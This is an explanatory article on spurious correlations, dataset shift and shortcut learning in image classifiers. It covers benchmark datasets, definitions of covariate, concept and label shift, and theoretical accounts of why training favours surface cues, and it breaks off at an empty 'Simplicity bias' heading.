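# Spurious correlations, dataset shift and whether input-side fixes repair a failing classifier

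## Classifiers, surface cues and new domains

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" for a piece of a tissue slide, or "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph. In machine learning, engineers fit the classifier to labelled examples instead of writing it by hand. It is usually accurate on new inputs that resemble the examples, but often much less accurate on inputs from a new domain, such as another hospital, camera, region or year. One common explanation is that the classifier relies on surface cues, such as the background of a photograph, whose link to the label is different in the new domain. Many proposed remedies work from the inputs alone, without new labels. They can raise accuracy in the new domain without making the classifier less dependent on the cue.

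### A bird classifier that relies on the background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a set of images that produces this failure under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

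They then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images, including the 56 unusual ones. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. A rule that used only the background would get every bird in an unusual place wrong, so a score of 60% means that the network makes some use of the bird. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was much closer to the background rule, scoring 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst combination.

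These networks had already been trained on other photographs. Without that earlier training, average accuracy falls too. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ordinary classifiers on the same birds from scratch and measured 88.8% accuracy on data like the training data and 32.2% on the worst combination. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) adds heat maps of the image regions that most affect a prediction. Among very confident predictions, the correct ones rely mainly on the bird, while the wrong ones rely relatively more on the background. A few heat maps can only illustrate this pattern, but they agree with the accuracy figures.

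*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows the effect in real photographs of cows, which recognition systems label correctly on alpine pastures but miss or mislabel on beaches. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

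### Fitting a function, and the two distributions

Write x for an input, y for its label and f for the classifier. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that is small when the prediction matches the label and large when it does not. Training searches a family of functions for one that makes the average loss over the n training examples small:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Minimising the average loss over the training examples is usually called empirical risk minimisation. A classifier trained this way can use any property of the image that lowers the loss, whether it belongs to the bird or to the forest behind it. Why training so often favours the background, even when the bird is clearly visible, is a separate question about how networks learn.

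The training examples come from a source distribution, which is a joint distribution of inputs and labels. People then use the classifier on a target distribution. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write that training lowers the expected loss on the source but does not optimise the expected loss on the target, which is what matters in use.

An ordinary test set does not reveal the problem, because engineers usually make it by splitting the collected data at random, so both parts follow the source distribution. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Three rules fit such data: the object's shape, its location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three also work on a random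 test split, so it cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers changed the locations, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had learned location.

### Kinds of shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the source and target joint distributions of x and y. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommended the term in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* after finding at least half a dozen names for the same idea. Three narrower terms specify which part of the joint distribution changes.

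Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the definition of a pedestrian stays the same.

Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of classifying news as "local" or "world", where the correct label for the same article depends on where the newspaper is located.

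Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used on an inbox where a tenth is spam. A message whose wording is equally common in spam and ordinary mail has a one in two chance of being spam in the training mail but a one in ten chance in the inbox, so label shift usually changes p(y|x) as well.

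A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), sorts the shifts that affect large pretrained models under the same three headings, but usage is still inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found definitions of covariate shift in which p(y|x) stays fixed and one in which it changes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same. This requires p(y|x) to change, so it is concept shift in the terms used here. For problems where the input determines the label, Moreno-Torres and colleagues limited "concept shift" to cases where p(x) stays fixed. They set aside cases where p(x) and p(y|x) both change as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Both can easily change at a new hospital, so it is more useful to define concept shift broadly, as any change in p(y|x).

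Whether p(y|x) has changed at an input is a meaningful question only if that input can occur in both distributions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the target contains inputs that the source never produces, because the source distribution leaves p(y|x) undetermined at those inputs. If the training data contain no night scenes, the claim that labels work the same way at night is an assumption rather than a finding from those data, though it may be a very safe one.

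### Spurious features, stable features and groups

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the source but whose link to the label does not hold in the target. A stable feature has the same link in both. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. In their example, 80% of the cows pictured in one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another. The difference suggests that pasture is not part of what makes something a cow.

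On this definition, a feature is spurious relative to a target. A forest background is an excellent predictor of landbirds if the target contains only birds photographed in their usual habitats. *Entropy Is Not Enough* defines spurious factors more narrowly, as those whose correlation with the label is positive in training and zero or negative in the target. In the broader sense used here, a background that matches the bird 95% of the time in the source and 60% of the time in the target is also spurious. Shortcut learning is the process by which a model comes to rely on such a feature.

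To measure how much a classifier relies on a spurious feature, researchers divide the data into groups, one for each pairing of label and feature. The bird images form four groups, with waterbirds and landbirds each shown on water and on land. Li and colleagues call the groups where the feature matches the label the majority and the others the minority. Average accuracy is a weighted mean over the groups, and Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a classifier can get 40% of them wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

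Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Papers on spurious correlation now commonly report it beside the average, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) treats a high value as a sign that the model relies less on the spurious feature. This is reasonable, but a low value is weaker evidence that the model relies on that feature, because a group can also score badly when its members are few or hard to recognise. To compute the measure, someone must first identify the cue and label it in the test images. Some papers also use such labels to select the trained model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Li and colleagues do not, arguing that the shift is rarely known in advance. Results from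 the two practices are not directly comparable.

### Four test sets

The bird image dataset is called Waterbirds. In its validation and test images, Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. Later researchers added variants, including one with corrected labels and one with a different mix of species in the minority group.

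ColoredMNIST, from Arjovsky and colleagues, replaces the bird with a handwritten digit and the background with a colour. Its construction has three steps:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get a preliminary label of 0, and digits 5 to 9 a preliminary label of 1.
2. A random quarter of these labels flip, and the result is the final label.
3. The colour, red or green, follows the final label, except that it flips with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

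A classifier that uses only the digit can be right 75% of the time in both training and test. One that uses only the colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. The spurious feature is therefore the better predictor in training, unlike in the bird data, where the species completely determines the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) builds versions of the data set in which the changed colour correlation is covariate shift and others in which p(y|x) changes.

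ImageNet-C tests how well a classifier handles corrupted images, rather than whether it relies on a planted cue. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) took the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large object-recognition collection with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 corruptions at five severities each. The corruptions fall into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and most have everyday causes. For example, poor light produces Gaussian noise, a fast-moving camera produces motion blur, and ice crystals on the lens produce frost. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the benchmark measures performance on distortions that are new to the network. Every class gets the same corruptions, so an effect such as fog carries no information about the label.

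Papers differ on how severe the corruption should be. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows a common practice and uses only severity 5, which gives 750,000 images. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. When the object is hidden, no remedy can recover the label from the image, so part of the measured error comes from lost information.

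Of the four collections, only Camelyon17 has a shift that arose naturally. The version in general use comes from *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice. It contains about 450,000 small patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Each patch is labelled by whether its centre contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data and a fourth the validation data. *WILDS* uses the fifth for testing because its patches look the most distinctive. The hospitals' patches differ mainly in staining. Tumour and normal patches are equally common in every split, so p(y) does not change.

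*WILDS* also cautions that robustness to synthetic shifts may not carry over to real ones. Three of these four test sets are synthetic, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail in a real setting such as a hospital.

### Three families of input-side fix

An input-side fix changes inputs, or learns from unlabelled inputs, without new labels from the target domain. These fixes fall into three families, which differ in when they act and what they need.

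Input adaptation rewrites each test input to resemble source data and leaves the classifier unchanged. For example, a program might recolour a slide from the fifth hospital to match the stains of the first three before the slide is classified. This requires some model of what source inputs look like.

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled target inputs to update a trained model during use. According to *WILDS*, it differs from older domain adaptation methods in degree, since those typically need the training set and a large pool of target inputs together, while test-time adaptation needs only the trained model and a small amount of target data. Because there are no labels to compute a loss from, many methods minimise the entropy of the model's predictions instead. For predicted class probabilities p₁, …, p_C, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability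 and largest when every class has the same probability. Minimising it pushes the model towards more confident predictions, whether or not they are correct.

Engineers apply data augmentation before deployment. They add altered copies of the training inputs, with new colours, blur or backgrounds, and keep the original labels. This requires no target data, but they need a good guess about which properties will vary.

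### Repair and masking

A fix from any of these families repairs the classifier if predictions stop depending on the spurious feature, so that accuracy holds when the correlation changes again. If measured accuracy in the target domain rises but the dependence remains, the fix only masks the problem.

ColoredMNIST illustrates the difference between masking a failure and repairing it. Suppose a classifier uses only the colour and scores 10% in the test environment. Reversing all its answers raises the score to 90%, well above the 75% achievable from the digit, but every prediction still depends only on the colour. In a new environment where colour and label agree 80% of the time, as they did in training, the reversed classifier scores 20%. A classifier that had switched to the digit would score 75% in all of these environments, so it would look worse than the reversed classifier if the two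 were compared only in the test environment.

The criterion applies to the whole path from raw input to prediction. Input adaptation doesn't change the classifier, so the classifier itself still relies on the background. But if the rewriting step removed every trace of the original background, the system as a whole would no longer depend on it, which would count as a repair. The distinction matters little on ImageNet-C, because the corruption is not tied to the label. It matters a great deal on Camelyon17, but the data record only the hospital and slide each patch came from, not which property of the stain a classifier might be using.

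## When a changed correlation is covariate shift and when it is concept shift

A change in the correlation between a spurious feature and the label is covariate shift if the stable feature fully determines the label, because p(y|x) then stays the same. If the stable feature leaves the label uncertain, a good source classifier also uses the spurious feature to predict it. Changing the correlation then changes p(y|x), which is concept shift.

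### A digit that agrees with the label 75% of the time

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced ColoredMNIST to two bits. One bit is 0 for low digits and 1 for high ones, and the other encodes the colour. Suppose both labels are equally common, and the two bits are independent given the label. The digit bit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both source and target, while the colour bit agrees with it 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target.

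The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability of label 1 divided by the probability of label 0. Without information about the image, the odds are 1. A digit value of 1 multiplies them by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a digit value of 0 divides them by 3. In the source, a colour value of 1 multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a colour value of 0 divides them by 9. In the target, the effect of colour is reversed.

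For an image with digit value 1 and colour value 0, the odds that y=1 are 3/9 in the source, so p(y=1) is 0.25. In the target, the odds are 3 × 9 = 27, so p(y=1) is about 0.96. This is concept shift because the probability of the label changes for the same image.

| Digit value | Colour value | Share of images, source → target | p(y=1), source → target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35% → 15% | 0.96 → 0.25 |
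| 1 | 0 | 15% → 35% | 0.25 → 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 15% → 35% | 0.75 → 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 35% → 15% | 0.04 → 0.75 |

The more likely label changes between source and target for all four kinds of image. The most accurate rule on the source uses the colour value as its prediction, and its accuracy falls from 90% on the source to 10% on the target. A rule that uses only the digit is 75% accurate on both.

Any rule that scores above 75% in the source must score below 75% in the target. If equal numbers of source and target images are pooled, the colour agrees with the label half the time and carries no information about it. No rule can then score above 75% on the pooled data.

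Trained networks come close to these figures. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the two ColoredMNIST training environments, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. The networks scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. No rule can average more than 85% on new images from the two training environments, so the networks had probably also memorised some training images. Networks that saw only greyscale images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment.

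Concept shift does not always change the best prediction. Kamath and colleagues also worked through a case where the digit is the stronger cue. It agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in two training environments. The rule with the lowest squared loss then predicts the digit value for every image, so its accuracy stays at 90% when the colour's agreement drops to 10%. But its confidence still depends on the colour, which someone who measured only accuracy would miss. For an image where both values are 1, p(y=1) falls from about 0.97 to 0.5, but the rule's confidence does not change. Its loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, while the loss of a digit-only rule stays at 0.18.

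### A digit that always agrees with the label

Now suppose the digit always agrees with the label, and the colour behaves as before. An image with digit value 1 has label 1 whatever its colour, in both source and target, so p(y|x) does not change. Only the mix of images changes. Images whose digit and colour values differ go from 10% of the total to 90%. This is pure covariate shift, and the digit-only rule is perfect in both domains.

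The source must contain at least a few images where the colour does not match the digit. If they always matched, the source data could not distinguish the digit rule from the colour rule. Waterbirds meets the equivalent condition because it includes 56 waterbirds on land. Species also determines the label, so the change in backgrounds counts as covariate shift.

Training can fail to find a perfect rule even when one exists. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which one input feature always equalled the label. A second feature, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. The model reached 100% accuracy in training and less than 40% in the target. Because p(y|x) was the same in both, concept shift cannot explain the failure,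 and the explanation has to come from how the model was fitted.

Concept shift varies in degree between these two cases. If the digit agrees with the label 99% of the time, p(y=1) for the image with digit value 1 and colour value 0 moves only from 0.92 to 0.999. The best source prediction goes against the digit only if the colour is more reliable.

### Label noise and the versions of ColoredMNIST

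Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call stable features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no information about the label once those features are known, and partially informative otherwise. Fully informative features do not have to predict the label perfectly, because the label may contain noise unrelated to the spurious feature.

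In ColoredMNIST, the order of two steps determines whether a changed colour correlation is concept shift or covariate shift. The labels are flipped before the digits are coloured, so the colour carries information about which labels flipped. If Arjovsky and colleagues had matched the colour to the digit first and flipped the labels afterwards, the labels would be just as noisy, but p(y=1) for a digit value of 1 would be 0.75 whatever the colour. The digit would then be fully informative, a changed colour correlation would be covariate shift, and the digit-only rule would be the best in both domains, with 75% accuracy.

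*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* compares four published versions:

| Version | Labels | Colour | Does p(y\|x) change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A quarter flipped | Follows the flipped label | Yes |
| Confounded | A quarter flipped | Indicates whether the label was flipped | Yes |
| Hybrid | A quarter flipped | A random mix of the two rules above | Yes |
| Covariate shift | None flipped | Random, but matching images are more likely to enter the training set | No |

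In the confounded version, which is the least intuitive, colour alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but it indicates whether the digit is reliable. In the training environment with the stronger link, a green image probably has a flipped label, so the best prediction is the opposite of the digit value. In the test environment, a green image probably has its original label. For a green image with digit value 1, p(y=1) again rises from 0.25 in that training environment to 0.96 in the test environment.

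The paper used these versions to compare ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. The invariant method did better on the three versions with flipped labels, though its error on the confounded one was still 0.45, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. On the covariate-shift version neither method had a clear advantage, and Ahuja and colleagues count both as failing there. A score on "ColoredMNIST" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

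Real datasets differ in the same way. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled image sets have fully informative stable features, because people label the object and ignore the background. They make an exception for blurred objects, where the labeller may rely on the background too. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly distinguish labels that people assign by looking at the input from labels that come from elsewhere. If an X-ray is labelled with a biopsy result, the image may leave the label uncertain, and p(y|x) can differ between groups of patients.

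### Leaving a variable out of the input

Whether a shift counts as covariate or concept shift also depends on what x includes. Let u be a variable that affects the label but is missing from x. Then

p(y|x) = Σᵤ p(y|x, u) · p(u|x)

Even if p(y|x, u) is the same in source and target, p(y|x) can change because p(u|x) does. Leaving u out of the input can therefore turn covariate shift into concept shift.

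In the perfect-digit example, p(y|x) does not change if x includes both digit and colour. If x records only the colour, p(y=1) for a colour value of 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The images and labels are the same whichever definition of x is used. The same thing can happen inside a network. If the early layers keep the colour and discard the digit, the shift is concept shift for the final layer, even though it is purely covariate shift in the raw images.

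*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) classifies shifts by what the hidden variable affects. If it affects the label only through x, a change in its distribution produces covariate shift. If it affects x only through the label, the change produces label shift. If it affects x and the label separately, covariate, label and concept shift can all occur at once. The paper treats this last case as the usual one. One of its examples is a model that uses household data to predict who receives food stamps. US states have different eligibility rules, so identical households in different states can have different outcomes.

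They also built a regression example in which the outcome rises with x inside every environment, but the hidden variable has a different average in each. A line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed for changing environments, including invariant risk minimisation, produced similar results. Looking for a relationship that holds in every environment is not enough if the data lack the variable that would reveal it.

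This may explain why image and table researchers often worry about different shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says that input shifts are prevalent in computer vision because human labels are consistent, and that concept shift is prevalent in tables because of missing variables and hidden confounders. A photograph usually shows the object that determines its label, while a row of census data may leave out much of what determines a person's income. This is a tendency, so researchers still have to measure how often each kind of shift occurs.

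Measuring it is harder when source and target inputs barely overlap. Chen and Xia propose pairing source inputs with nearby target inputs and comparing the labels within each pair. The pairs come from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. They prove the bound

target error ≤ source error + a · (covariate shift) + b · (concept shift)

where a and b depend on how sharply the classifier and the loss respond to small changes. On ColoredMNIST the estimated bound tracked the target error well over the course of training.

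However, their measure of concept shift can be large even when p(y|x) has not changed. In the perfect-digit example, 80% of the images must be paired with a target image that has a different digit or a different colour. If a difference in colour adds more distance than a difference in digit, the pairing with the smallest total distance matches these images to images of the same colour and the opposite label. The measured concept shift is then about 0.8, although p(y|x) is identical in the two domains. Chen and Xia computed distances in the network's internal representation, where colour may well count for more than shape, so a large value does not establish that the labelling rule changed.

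### The same change as label shift over pairs

A changed correlation can also be described as a change in how common each combination of label and cue is. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) treats each combination as one combined label. In the 75% example, the two combinations where colour and label match each make up 45% of the source and 5% of the target. The two mismatched combinations go from 5% to 45% each. Within a combination, the images have the same distribution in both domains.

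This is label shift over pairs rather than ordinary label shift, because the colours that go with a given label have changed. We can therefore correct the predictions by multiplying the source probability of each pair by the ratio of its target share to its source share, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. For the image with digit value 1 and colour value 0, label 1 gets 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and label 0 gets 0.75/9 ≈ 0.083. After rescaling, p(y=1) is 0.96, as before.

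Seen this way, the colour remains useful in the target, provided the classifier uses the target's correlation. Sun and colleagues compare this to a medical test, where a positive result is more likely to be correct if the disease is common among people like the patient. They varied the correlation in a version of ColoredMNIST and in a set of chest X-rays. Ordinary classifiers got steadily worse as the target correlation moved away from the source correlation, while classifiers that ignored the cue performed about the same throughout. Classifiers corrected for the new shares did better than both when the target correlation was strong in either direction.

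Such a correction does not repair the classifier, because it needs new shares each time the correlation changes. It requires knowing the target shares, and estimating them from unlabelled inputs has its own problems. It also assumes that the images within each pair stay the same. This assumption fails if a new scanner blurs every image, and it fails in the confounded version of ColoredMNIST, where the digits that go with a given label and colour change between environments.

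### Why more source data can make things worse

Under covariate shift, more source data should help in principle. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that ordinary training approaches the best rule for every environment as the data grow. The proof assumes that each environment covers all possible inputs and that the family of functions contains the right one. Under concept shift, more source data bring the classifier closer to the best source rule, which may be poor for the target.

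In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024) worked out when this does harm in a simple model. The outcome is a weighted sum of input features plus noise. The weights change from β in the source to β̃ in the target, while the distribution of inputs stays fixed. The learner is ridge regression, which fits a linear function with a penalty on large weights.

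If all features vary equally, the two extremes are easy to compare:

- With no data, the fitted weights are zero and the target error, apart from noise, is ‖β̃‖².
- With unlimited data, the fitted weights are β and the target error is ‖β − β̃‖².

Source data help only if the second number is smaller, which requires β·β̃ > ½‖β‖². Nguyen and colleagues write this condition as κ cos θ > 1/2, where κ is the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ is the angle between them. They show that, with many features and the penalty that works best on the source, the target error only rises or only falls between the extremes, so below the threshold more source data always increases it. Noise affects how fast the error changes but not the threshold.

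If some features keep their weights in the target and the rest become uninformative, more data hurt when fewer than half the features keep their weights. If the rest instead reverse, as colour does in ColoredMNIST, more data hurt sooner. By the same formula, this happens once the reversed features account for over a quarter of ‖β‖².

A learner needs fewer examples to pick up high-variance features than low-variance ones. If the low-variance features shift strongly, the target error therefore falls at first, then rises once the learner has enough data to use them. If the strong shift is in the high-variance features instead, the error rises first and falls later.

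Nguyen and colleagues found similar behaviour outside the linear model. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fit linear functions from examples in their input. When the final question followed a sufficiently different function, longer lists of examples made the answers worse. They also trained simple classifiers on up to 60,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing, then shuffled the lower-variance features between test images to break those features' link to the label. When only a few features were left intact, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. These experiments support the general pattern, but the threshold of one half is specific to the linear model and should not be used to predict when an image classifier will fail.

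## Why training settles on a surface cue when a reliable one is available

Networks trained on Waterbirds rely partly on the background even though, unlike the colour in the original ColoredMNIST, it adds no information about the label beyond what the stable feature provides. This happens because of how training selects among the many rules that fit the same examples.

### A linear model with a perfect feature

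The linear experiment of Puli and colleagues is simple enough to show how this selection works. Each input is a list of 300 numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The label y and the shortcut z are each +1 or −1, and z equals y in 90% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. The constant B is 10, which makes the shortcut ten times as large as the stable feature. The other 298 numbers, δ, are random noise with variance 1, unrelated to the label.

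The model computes a score a·Bz + b·y + c·δ and uses its sign as the prediction. Here a is the weight on the shortcut, b is the weight on the stable feature, and the vector c contains the weights on the noise. With b = 1 and the other weights at zero, the model would classify every input correctly in both domains.

Gradient descent did not find this solution, and target accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the data. By then the training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the optimisation had not stalled. The model correctly classified about 90% of new inputs where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it did not. A model that depended more on the stable feature than on the shortcut would score at least 50% in both groups. A neural network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 similar examples, failed in the same way.

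### Why the maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut

The margin of an example is its label times its score, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Training minimised the log-loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once every training prediction is right, gradient descent can still lower the loss by making the weights larger. As the weights grow, their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

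The outcome then depends on which rule reaches a margin of 1 with the smallest weight norm. Suppose the model has d inputs and the shortcut disagrees with the label in k of the n training examples, called the exceptions.

1. Using only the stable feature requires b = 1, at a cost of 1.
2. Using only the shortcut requires a = 1/B. With B = 10 the cost is 0.01, but the exceptions get a margin of −1.
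3. Noise can correct the exceptions. Multiply each exception's noise vector by its label, add the results together, and use the sum, scaled by a small number γ, as the noise weights c. An exception's own noise is part of this sum, so its margin rises by about γd. For any other example the products mostly cancel, and its margin changes by only about γ√(kd).
4. Setting γ = 2/d lifts the exceptions from −1 to about +1. These noise weights cost about 4k/d.

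The total, 1/B² + 4k/d, is far below 1 if B is large and the exceptions are few compared with d. The resulting classifier uses the shortcut for most of the data and memorises the rest. Memorised noise doesn't help on new inputs, so it usually misclassifies new exceptions.

A rule that relies mainly on the stable feature can also use noise to reduce its cost. But the shortcut doesn't reduce that cost on the majority, so the rule has to use noise for many more examples. Puli and colleagues show that the cost of such a rule stays above roughly 10k/d when d is much larger than k and fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions.

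Their theorem states that the maximum-margin solution has B·a > b, meaning that it depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). It requires a large enough n and three further conditions:

- k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁ · k · log(3n)
- B > C₂ · √(d/k)

The constant C₁ in the proof is more than five million. For 1,000 examples with 100 exceptions, d would have to exceed four billion, so the theorem does not cover the experiment with 300 inputs. Puli and colleagues also derive a version for models with fewer weights than training examples, to show that the failure does not require an oversized model. With the same constants, that version applies only if fewer than about one example in 100 million is an exception. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the experiment is better evidence than the theorem that the failure occurs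 at ordinary sizes.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is a standard remedy for memorisation. In a version with 800 inputs, the best penalty raised target accuracy only to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it. Puli and colleagues explain that the penalty favours the shortcut because the shortcut's large scale lets a small weight have a large effect.

### Training for equal margins

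In this problem, a classifier that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut tends to give larger margins to examples where the shortcut matches the label. Puli and colleagues prove that if there are more examples than weights, any linear classifier with exactly equal margins on the training data uses only the stable feature. Any weight on the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others, and there are too few noise weights to cancel the difference on every example.

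They therefore replaced the log-loss with losses that decrease until the margin reaches a threshold and increase beyond it, an approach they call margin control. The simplest version adds a penalty proportional to the squared score. In the linear experiment, margin control brought target accuracy to about 100% within 5,000 passes.

They also tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the researchers chose settings without group labels.

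| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best margin-control loss |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 57.5% | 76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.7% | 67.8% |

Each figure averages only two runs, but all four of Puli and colleagues' losses beat ordinary training on all three datasets. On CelebA, adjusting the learning rate and weight decay changed ordinary training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. They attribute this to large values of both settings, which stop margins from growing unevenly.

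Even with margin control, the networks misclassified about a fifth of the hardest Waterbirds group. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the maximum-margin bias is not the only major cause. They analysed a linear network trained on clusters of examples, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. They used the squared loss, which is smallest when every margin equals 1 and so already favours equal margins. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the weight on the direction of a cluster is

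π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the average variance within clusters. For σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. For σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Common patterns therefore dominate when examples vary a lot within their clusters, as real images do. In the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues, the stable feature does not vary at all within a class, so perfectly equal margins are possible. This may be why margin control works so much better there than on photographs.

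### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had earlier studied an even smaller problem without noise. Each input consists of two numbers, a stable feature equal to the label and a shortcut that usually matches it. All four combinations of label and shortcut occur in training. The maximum-margin classifier does not use the shortcut, however strong the correlation, because its decision boundary depends only on which points occur, not how often. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two properties of training data, which they call skews, that make classifiers use the shortcut anyway.

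Geometric skew arises because some examples of a class are harder to classify from the stable features than others. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, a linear classifier needed larger weights to fit more examples with a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this growth but did not derive it. Because of it, fitting the few examples where the shortcut fails takes only small weights on the stable features, while fitting the whole dataset takes large ones. The solution with the smallest weights therefore relies on the shortcut for the majority and uses the stable features just enough to fit the exceptions.

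Let r be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions divided by the size needed for all the data, using only stable features. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight s satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1

The value of s is at least 0.6 when r = 0.04 and cannot be positive when r = 1. As exceptions become rarer, r shrinks and the lower bound on s approaches 1, where reversing the shortcut can reverse a prediction. Puli and colleagues object that a positive shortcut weight alone does not establish a failure, and they give an example of a classifier that has one and still classifies every exception correctly. Their theorem therefore compares the two weights.

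Statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. In the four-point problem, every example starts with about the same loss, so the first updates follow the average of label times input. If the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time, its weight grows 0.9 times as fast as the stable feature's. Later updates correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The shortcut's influence relative to the stable feature declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger.

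To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that did not. They repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so it leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the cue, for both handwritten digits and photographs.

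Slow convergence could also explain part of the failure in Puli and colleagues' linear experiment, because the model may not be close to its final direction after 50,000 passes. The explanations are compatible, and Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains the failure in even the simplest tasks.

### Simplicity bias

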